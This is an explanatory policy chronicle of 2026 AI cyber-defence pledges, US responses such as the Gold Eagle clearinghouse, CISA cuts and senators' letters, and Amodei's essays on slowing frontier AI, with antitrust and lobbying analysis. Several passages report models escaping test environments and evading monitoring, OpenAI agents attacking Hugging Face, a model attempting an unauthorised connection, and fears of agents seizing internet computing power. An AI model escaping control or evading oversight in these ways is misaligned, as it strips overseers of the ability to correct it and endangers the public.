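In August some security researchers complained that they had lost access to an OpenAI programme for defenders. Any programme that gives people access to models with strong hacking abilities has to remove those who abuse them, so the complaints alone don't show that OpenAI was wrong to remove these researchers.

Such a scheme will also remove some honest users, perhaps more of them than criminals. Suppose that 10 of Daybreak's 2,000 approved organisations misuse it, and that OpenAI's monitoring catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 1,990. (Apart from the 2,000, these numbers are invented.) OpenAI will then cut off about 40 honest organisations, which is more than four in five of those that lose access. It could reduce the harm with a quick appeal and a warning before it cuts anyone off. That matters more for a utility in the middle of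 a repair than for a researcher. The signatories of the August letter asked governments to expand trusted access faster, but did not propose any rights for the organisations that depend on it.

### What other signatories pledged

The September commitment was a hundred times the $10 million in credits that OpenAI had offered defenders earlier in 2026. Anthropic had made the biggest previous pledge in April, when it announced Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in credits for its Mythos model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

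The two programmes help at different stages. Glasswing began mainly with large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. If one of them repairs a flaw in an operating system, every hospital that installs the update is safer, including hospitals outside the programme. Daybreak for Frontline Defenders is for the organisations that have to install the update. Glasswing's approach costs less per organisation protected, but it does little for a utility that can't switch off a pump to update it.

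There is no public sign that Google, Microsoft or any of the banks that signed has made a comparable pledge in response to the letter. Microsoft was already working with the American Hospital Association to help rural hospitals. The financial signatories included Capital One, Mastercard and Visa, as Otto noted. Any of them could afford to match Anthropic's $4 million in cash, but the letter asked only frontier AI companies for "significant funding", so the banks have not broken a promise.

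The signatories also wanted AI companies to make AI agents traceable. By mid-November that had not happened in banking. Two US senators reported in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that unauthorised agents had got into customers' accounts at major American banks. In some cases a bank could not tell whether an agent was working for the customer or for someone the customer did not know.

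### The June executive order

President Trump had ordered most of the government's work on AI and cyber defence twelve weeks before the letter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order of 2 June, gave officials these tasks, among others:

- CISA was to make it easier for local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models "where appropriate".
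- The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse that would check reports of software flaws and coordinate the repairs.
- The White House budget office was to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities.
- Several agencies were to design a voluntary framework in which AI developers and the government would together choose "trusted partners" to receive powerful models early.
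- The attorney general was to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The August letter would have given officials few new ideas apart from its request for money. The order provided no money, since it applied only as far as Congress had already funded the agencies. Its clause on grants would have helped developers of detection tools rather than the essential services the signatories had in mind.

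### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse began work under the name Gold Eagle. Digital Policy Alert's *Initiative implementing AI cybersecurity clearinghouse rules* dates the launch to 14 July, six weeks before the letter. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with critical infrastructure operators and open-source developers. They collect reports of flaws, check which ones are real, rank them, and send fixes or advice to the organisations at risk.

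Clearinghouses also try to stop different organisations from scanning the same software. AI has made this coordination more useful. If a hundred companies scan the same open-source program with similar models, its two or three volunteer maintainers may receive a hundred reports of one flaw. A clearinghouse can send them a single report with the evidence attached.

Officials set up Gold Eagle with the government's "existing authorities and resources", according to the White House (2026), so it brought no new money either. According to the launch announcement, it had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but the announcement gave no figures for how many had been repaired.

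Companies may hesitate to use Gold Eagle. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that reports its weaknesses to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share information about threats, but it was close to expiring in November. If Congress lets it lapse, lawyers will have more reason to advise against reporting, and Gold Eagle will probably receive less information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that on 12 November a federal task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

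### Cuts at CISA

CISA has field staff who know the managers of local water systems and hospitals, so much of the practical help the signatories wanted would naturally go through it. But more than a thousand people, including experts in AI security, had left the agency during the cuts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May an industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew who at CISA to give threat information to (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

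In late August, at about the time of the letter, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to operators of critical infrastructure, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). CISA said it was removing redundant services. A utility loses little if another agency or a private company offers the same assessment free. But CISA also had too few staff, and it didn't announce a yearlong review of its services until October, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An agency would normally do such a review before deciding which services were redundant.

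James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that CISA had already stopped functioning. That seems too strong, since the agency still issues orders and warnings and helps run Gold Eagle. His argument that small water utilities need CISA as a backstop is more convincing.

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said hundreds of new staff would soon arrive, but the administration asked for about $2.49 billion for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, $386 million (13%) less than it received in 2025. The Brennan Center put the proposed cut at $700 million, presumably because it measured from a different starting point. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told McKay that the proposal would remove most or all of CISA's remaining field support for infrastructure operators, and called the combination of hiring and cutting "deeply confused".

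Congress decides CISA's final budget, and has been less willing than the president to cut it. When the administration asked for a cut of $495 million in 2025, Congress reduced the cut to around $300 million.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He said it would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. CISA had no visible part in the task force, and four weeks later officials were still leaving the agency out of public discussion of it (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure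 operators.

Their concern is reasonable. An intelligence director can learn from secret sources that a foreign group is planning to attack water systems, but somebody has to phone the utilities, explain the warning in terms a part-time technician can use, and help with the repair. CISA was set up for that kind of work. Its absence was not sudden, since Axios had reported in May that the agency was taking a back seat in the response to Mythos.

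The task force loosely matches the signatories' request for national coordination. But it came after AI agents had broken into real organisations in the summer and early autumn, and a few days after President Trump hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House. Either is a better explanation for the task force than the August letter.

### What the national cyber director said

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest to describing the kind of government policy the signatories wanted. On 29 September he told a telecoms industry event that officials were working with infrastructure operators "to get models deployed throughout sectors as quickly as possible" (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). He wanted chief executives to know which AI agents run on their systems and what those agents can access. He also thought the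 government should create incentives to replace equipment that manufacturers no longer support, which is close to what McFarlane and other critics of the letter had asked for.

Cairncross traced the policy to "the Mythos moment" in the spring, which he said had crystallised the administration's work. The dates support him, because the order and Gold Eagle both came after Mythos and before the letter, although an official might have political reasons for not crediting a group of companies, as Lutnick did in June.

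The national cyber director also defended a programme that lets private companies help the government deter cybercriminals, according to *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* (Geller, 2026). The signatories' request to "impose costs on attackers" could be read as asking for such a programme. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which rejects private "hack back", would presumably want to know how closely officials supervise the companies.

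### Two letters from senators

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration twice that autumn. Their first letter, on 13 October, sought federal safety standards for advanced AI, independent testing of models, and defensive AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they said companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions.

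Only the third aim resembles what the August signatories wanted. The other two would put duties or scrutiny on the AI developers among those signatories. The senators wanted standards for the places where companies train and test their models, to stop agents escaping (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They also wanted government laboratories to test models for cyber and biological dangers and for the ability to escape. The August letter barely mentioned the risk that its signatories' own agents would attack someone.

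The second letter, dated 17 November, is much closer to the signatories' requests. Cantwell and Rounds urged the Super Intelligence Force to start a "national cyber defense grand challenge", in which companies, laboratories and agencies would use AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software. They wanted CISA to help spread defensive AI to banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses. Noting that a repair can take weeks or months, they also asked for ways to protect exposed systems in the meantime.

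The senators were more specific than the companies about how to measure whether the effort worked. They would require participants to show that they had cut the time between the discovery of a critical flaw and effective protection against it. NIST would develop independent ways to measure that time and the reliability of repairs. The senators also wanted a plan that names the agency responsible for each task, sets milestones and specifies the resources needed. Such a plan would settle several disputes between the August signatories and their critics, including whether industrial systems can be protected in time.

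The companies' letter may have influenced the senators, who made similar requests eleven weeks later, but Cantwell and Rounds did not mention it and gave other reasons for writing. In October AI had uncovered serious flaws, some of them decades old, in PHP, a programming language that millions of websites use, and some governments and companies had taken their sites offline to make repairs. The senators also cited the banks' trouble with agents, a series of attacks in Japan, and a test in which a Chinese model tried to connect to a server in China without permission. They drew on Operation Patchlight for the challenge. It was a proposal from the Institute for Progress, one of the think tanks behind the June letter on synthetic DNA.

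The August letter may have helped to make defensive AI for hospitals and utilities a familiar idea in Washington, but this kind of influence leaves no record. The senators' letters are also only requests. They have more weight than a company's because senators vote on budgets, but they do not oblige the task force to do anything.

### Other governments and financial regulators

The August signatories addressed governments everywhere, but no public response to their requests has emerged from the British or German government or from the European Commission. Two German companies, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, were among the signatories, Crellin reported. Richard Horne of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre discussed the threat with Sky News but did not promise money or access. Britain and France pursued AI initiatives of their own.

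The European Union strengthened the flow of information about threats soon after the letter. The reporting duties in its Cyber Resilience Act, which were due to begin on 11 September 2026, give manufacturers 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so it was not a response to the letter.

Financial regulators do not appear to have responded either, although banks, payment companies and insurers made up the second-largest group of signatories. The closest thing to a response is the US Treasury's role in Gold Eagle, which predates the letter.

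### Cash and credit

Company pledges and public budgets pay for different things, though they look similar in headlines. The table lists cash separately from credits, which companies value at their own list prices.

| Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, earlier in 2026 | $10 million | Credits |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits |
| Anthropic, gifts to open-source groups | $4 million | Cash |
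| OpenAI, after the water attacks | Up to $1 million | Credits, with access and technical help |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion over six months | Subsidised access, training and support; no cash figure |
| US grants to state and local governments | $1 billion over four years, ending in 2025 | Cash |
| CISA, budget request for 2027 | $2.49 billion for one year | Cash, $386 million less than in 2025 |
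| New US money for essential services since the letter | None announced | |

Identified cash makes up less than 1% of the company pledges in the table. OpenAI may spend some of its $1 billion on trainers and partners, which would raise that share, but it has not published a figure.

The federal grants came from the 2021 infrastructure law, which set aside $1 billion for the cybersecurity of state and local governments. States had to pass at least 80% of the money to local governments, and a quarter had to benefit rural areas. States also had to contribute a growing share themselves, which reached 40% in the last year. The law funded the programme only up to the 2025 fiscal year. Congress does not appear to have voted a comparable sum since, and the Water Safety Shield Act's $600 million a year is still a proposal.

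OpenAI's headline figure therefore equals everything the federal programme provided in four years. But a town could use a grant to pay a contractor, install backups or hire a shared security officer, while it can use OpenAI's credit only for OpenAI's models and any accompanying training. A small utility usually needs people more than it needs credits. The $386 million that the administration wants to cut from CISA would employ 1,930 specialists for a year, assuming an illustrative cost of $200,000 each. AI could make each of them more productive, so credits work best alongside staff and are a poor replacement for those who have left.

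### The requests, one by one

In the letter, OpenAI and the other signatories made six requests of governments. The table shows the status of each request in the United States as of early December.

| Request | What the government did | Result | Could the letter explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share threat information and coordinate the response | Launched Gold Eagle, then the Super Intelligence Force | Already under way | No for Gold Eagle; unlikely for the task force |
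| Fund cyber defence, starting with essential services | Announced no new money and proposed a smaller CISA budget | Unmet | There is no action to explain |
| Speed up trusted access programmes | Worked with companies to get models to infrastructure operators | Already under way | Perhaps slightly |
| Give hospitals, utilities and local governments defensive AI | Told CISA in June to help them get it; OpenAI subsidises some | Partly met | Not for the government's part |
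| Give them authorised testing and hands-on support | Ended six kinds of free assessment | Unmet | There is no action to explain |
| Impose costs on attackers | Gave priority to prosecutions; defended a role for companies | Already under way | No, the order on prosecutions came in June |

No request qualifies as fully met. Three match things the government was already doing, and on testing it moved in the opposite direction.

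The strongest case that the letter influenced policy concerns trusted access. Before it appeared, the administration had reportedly asked for limits on wider access to the most capable cyber tools. A month after it appeared, Cairncross wanted models deployed as quickly as possible. If officials dropped their objection in September, the support of more than 100 companies could have contributed. But the June order had already directed CISA to help hospitals and utilities get advanced models, so Cairncross may have been describing that policy. Knowing when officials changed their instructions to OpenAI or Anthropic would help decide between the two explanations.

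A town that gets Daybreak free through OpenAI's subsidies has the defensive AI that the signatories wanted it to have, though not from a government. The subsidies are weak evidence that the letter persuaded anyone, because OpenAI organised the letter and was probably planning both at once. Pledges from other companies would be better evidence.

CISA officials very likely decided to end the free assessments before they could have read the letter, so the decision was not a rejection of it. Keeping the assessments closed after the review of services would be a rejection, if officials did so knowing that the companies with the most to sell had asked for more public testing.

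The request for money could still succeed. The US government is running on a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Such laws usually continue existing programmes at about their old level and do not start new ones, so a fund for hospitals and water utilities would probably have to wait for a full-year budget. If Congress creates one, the signatories will have a claim to credit for any provisions that were not in the drafts that existed before 27 August.

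## September to December 2026: AI executives ask Washington to slow the field

July's employee petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI. Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay saying that the slowdown should start. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, and unlike most of the July signatories, these executives can change their companies' training schedules.

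Pressure from employees continued after the petition. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

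He still thought the six-month pause requested in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. They have plenty to study in current models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
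2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was a promise about his own company. The second required his competitors' cooperation, and he acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support.

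### What the other executives endorsed

In a post that the blogger Manton Reece quotes, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported his later explanation that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. This promise is hard to check because nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast the company could otherwise have gone, so it could describe almost any extra safety work as pacing.

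Musk gave a less substantial endorsement, agreeing with Amodei's assessment. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted him among three chief executives calling for a global slowdown. Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, according to Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. There is no public sign that Musk, Hassabis or Nadella matched the commitment on evaluators that day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown.

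The part of the September call about outside evaluators is the one that produced results. In October Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluation group METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), keeping the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These arrangements do not themselves slow a company down, but they let outsiders see whether it is keeping a promise to do so.

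### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release stronger models before June, their customers would wait longer for a better product than they would if the companies competed. A plaintiff could call that agreement a limit on output.

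Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. An even closer precedent is the Justice Department's 1969 suit against the big American carmakers, which was settled before judgment. It accused them of agreeing to hold back devices that reduced pollution. The carmakers allegedly delayed a technology that protected the public, whereas the AI companies would be delaying one they consider risky, but both cases involve an agreement between competitors not to compete to develop a better product.

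The law leaves companies two safer choices, which are to slow down individually or to ask the government together for a law. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law generally does not stop competitors from jointly petitioning the government, even for a law that would hurt other businesses. Most open letters to governments therefore carry little antitrust risk.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). There is no public sign that a court had ruled by early December.

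The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since courts do not infer an agreement just because competitors say or do similar things. Their most useful evidence may be Altman's statement that OpenAI would "do the same" as Anthropic, which reads like an answer to an invitation. But Altman was promising to admit evaluators, which does not limit what OpenAI can sell. He and Musk also agreed more generally about pacing, but neither named a date, model or amount of computing.

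Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, and Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They could both be right, because the antitrust risk depends on what companies discuss. Two companies probably face little legal risk if they share ways to detect an agent that has escaped its test environment, but much more if they agree on when to start their next training runs.

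The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts and published their answers in November as *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption carries a risk because executives who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices and launch dates. But guidance would still leave companies open to antitrust lawsuits that only Congress could rule out. A promise by the Justice Department not to sue does not bind a subscriber or a state's attorney general, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

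Congress could also require every frontier company to slow down. The companies would then not need an agreement, and obeying a statute is not conspiracy. In November Amodei asked for legislation of this kind.

### Amodei's five rules

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on 30 November, is an early outline of a federal law. He continues to think that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises them, they are:

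1. Risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, with disclosure of serious incidents.
2. Compulsory testing by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, on the model of bank supervisors.
4. A waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
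5. Capability thresholds that a model may not pass, in training or in use, unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The second and fourth demands go well beyond anything in the July petition. A power over internal training would cover models the public never sees, which matters because a company can use a strong model for research long before selling it.

Amodei also took positions on two questions that companies usually prefer to leave open. He wanted federal law to mainly set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas, and he did not want complying with the new rules to protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both positions, but objected that Amodei asserts without argument that careful management can make the risks very small.

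### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law. Researchers could keep working with the older model during that time, so a 60-day wait would delay the next model by less than 60 days. As an invented example, suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with help from its old one. The table shows how long it would need if the new model started helping after each wait.

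| Waiting period | If the new model would halve the work to 60 days | If it would cut the work to 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

With a 60-day wait, for example, researchers finish half of the work using the old model, then finish the other half with the new one in 30 days or in 6, depending on how much it speeds them up. The rule does little while AI gives researchers only modest help and has its greatest effect when a new model could do months of research in days, which is the situation Amodei fears. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so the middle column is closer to present conditions.

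Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends, and took it as a sign of the pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. The prisoner's dilemma predicts such a gap when a company waits alone. In the example, the 14-day wait delays the company by a week if the new model halves the work, whereas the legal wait would delay it by 30 to 45 days. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait.

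A wait would also be hard to enforce. During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make future models more capable, and some research serves both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant, and a company would have an incentive to classify the project as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could read the project plans and object, which is one reason the third rule matters to the fourth.

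Anthropic probably gave up more with its other steps. It delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until January at the earliest. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways of detecting misuse, and began moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Its staff used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

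He also pointed out that six weeks is a long time in this industry, where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The delay therefore uses up about 12% to 23% of that lead, if Chinese developers keep going and Anthropic makes no progress by other means. This is better evidence of sincerity than any signature on the July petition, because the company accepted the loss before anyone else agreed to. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public earlier that month, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

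### Washington's answers

President Trump responded to the September call within days, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears about AI, The Times of Israel reported on 13 September. The next day he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026).

His administration nevertheless took some steps that resembled parts of Amodei's plan. During a state visit in September, it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei describes as advocating measures similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. In October the president created the Super Intelligence Force. Amodei's essay can have had little influence on the hotline, because Treasury Secretary Bessent had outlined an agenda for talks with China in August.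 It is more likely to have influenced the accord, which came after two companies had promised to admit evaluators, but advocating such evaluators is much weaker than requiring them.

In early November the president said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). These remarks leave room for voluntary measures but very little for a law that blocks training runs, which Amodei asked for on 30 November.

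David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had made a similar accusation in July, when Anthropic refused to sign the letter defending open-weight models.

Congress was more receptive, though it had passed nothing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill under discussion, in July. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked for federal safety standards and independent tests. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that month that some members had deep reservations about any AI law that did not also restrain state or federal regulation.

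The midterm elections weakened those members' position. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, judges strong AI legislation much more likely than before but notes that it would still need the president's signature. If he vetoes it, supporters will need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Amodei published his outline after the elections, when its chances had already improved.

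### Who would bear each rule?

Sacks made his charge in two words, but there is a fuller argument for it. Each new generation of models costs a fortune to train. If all the leading companies slowed down together, they could spend less on the race while customers kept paying for existing models, which is roughly what a cartel tries to achieve. A waiting period could also preserve the leading company's advantage. If Anthropic is two months ahead and every company has to wait two months, it stays two months ahead. Tests, assessments and resident evaluators cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China, whose developers sell cheap alternatives to his products. His new shareholders would profit from all of these measures, which he can present as caution.

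The argument fits some of the proposals much better than others.

| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | Who might gain commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Companies at or near the frontier | Few, since the leaders already write such reports |
| Testing, with power to block | Mainly a company whose model fails | Its competitors, and the licensed testers |
| Embedded evaluators | Frontier companies that have none | Anthropic and OpenAI, which have begun already |
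| Waiting period | Mainly the company with the strongest internal model | Followers, if the rule spares models that only catch up |
| Capability thresholds | Companies whose safety work lags behind | Companies with large safety teams |
| Tighter chip controls | Chinese developers and American chipmakers | American AI developers |

Chip controls fit the theory best because the burden falls entirely on others. They may still be good policy, but Anthropic's support for them is not evidence that the company is sacrificing anything.

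The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. For anyone who suspects regulatory capture, the important detail is which models a law would require to wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to a model that advances the frontier. If a law copied that wording, a company in third place could use each new model at once while the leader waited, and the gap would shrink. If the law instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, every company near the frontier would wait equally and the leader's position would be safer.

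The rules would exempt most startups, and a company that can afford a frontier training run can afford a few evaluators. The difficulty for a newcomer would come when it caught up and the rules began to apply to it, but the leaders would have the same duties.

Under Wei's definition, capture also requires harm to the public. A slowdown would delay benefits to the public, and by Amodei's account the loss could be large, since he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Whether the delay would harm the public on balance depends on how dangerous the models are. Sacks and Amodei disagree about that, and calling the plan capture assumes that the harm from delay outweighs the reduction in risk.

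### The bill Anthropic showed to Congress

A company's private requests are a better test of its motives than an essay. On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing some congressional offices a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The bill would also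 override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws.

Safety advocates were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it already is to stop a dangerous model. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, with no licence or standards. An AI company could pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

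The blocking power was so narrow that it might not have covered the danger Amodei described in his September essay. He feared a catastrophe 6 to 12 months away, and a judge could easily decide that such a danger was not imminent. The Commerce Department might therefore have lost a case based on the incident that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown.

Anthropic also had a reason to want a court involved. In June Commerce Secretary Lutnick had used a secret order to force it to withdraw two models. A bill that requires the government to go to a judge would protect the company from another such order and everyone else from arbitrary ones. Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on suspension by any other agency.

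His reply appears at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino explained that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's existing policy ideas written as a bill, and that some ideas in the pacing essay were too new to include. The damage thresholds came from California law. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them, and that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

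Mowshowitz objected to the draft. He argued that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information about what was happening inside the company. Both objections are strong, although officials used the power to stop a model first very badly in June.

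| Issue | Anthropic's draft bill, published in October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides some on AI safety | States free to go further in most areas |
| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Government or licensed third parties |
| Blocking a model | Court order, after proof of imminent catastrophe | Power to block releases and internal training |
| Waiting period | None | 60 to 90 days |
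| Lawsuits over harm | Leaves state liability law in place | Leaves existing liability in place |

The draft's approach to state laws was also in tension with Anthropic's public statements. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company told Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic could reply that the draft was meant to be that law, but few safety advocates would have called it rigorous.

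There are at least three explanations for the difference between October and November. Anthropic may have wanted weak rules all along and spoken more boldly in public. It may have written the draft for a Republican Congress that would not pass anything stronger. Or Amodei may have changed his mind as the models improved. He had already complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that politics moved far too slowly for AI, so some of his urgency predates the leak. The backlash and the election results could each have pushed him further. A revised draft would help to decide between these explanations, but none has become public. If the text Anthropic gives Congress in 2027 includes licensed evaluators, a 60-day wait and power over internal training, the November essay was a real request.

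### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies spend most of their political money on work that produces no public letter. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice its quarterly average in 2025. These totals are not broken down by bill, so they do not show whether Anthropic's lobbyists pressed harder for safety rules or for the override of state laws.

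Campaign spending is larger and is better evidence of what the donors want. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour light national rules in place of separate state laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had set aside $65 million for state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

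Anthropic's $20 million gift is consistent with its public requests and equals about ten quarters of its lobbying spending at the 2026 rate. The gift also suggests that the large AI companies don't all want the same rules, since Anthropic was paying to defeat some candidates that other AI donors supported. Brockman gave his money personally, so his donation does not commit OpenAI. But it went to a fund that opposes separate state rules, while OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that the company would keep supporting state laws that strengthen AI safety.

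The AI industry's campaign groups spent more on the midterms than the pro-safety groups, but Transformer judged afterwards that the industry groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It doubted, though, that AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

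## April to November 2026: governments and civil society groups publish their own texts

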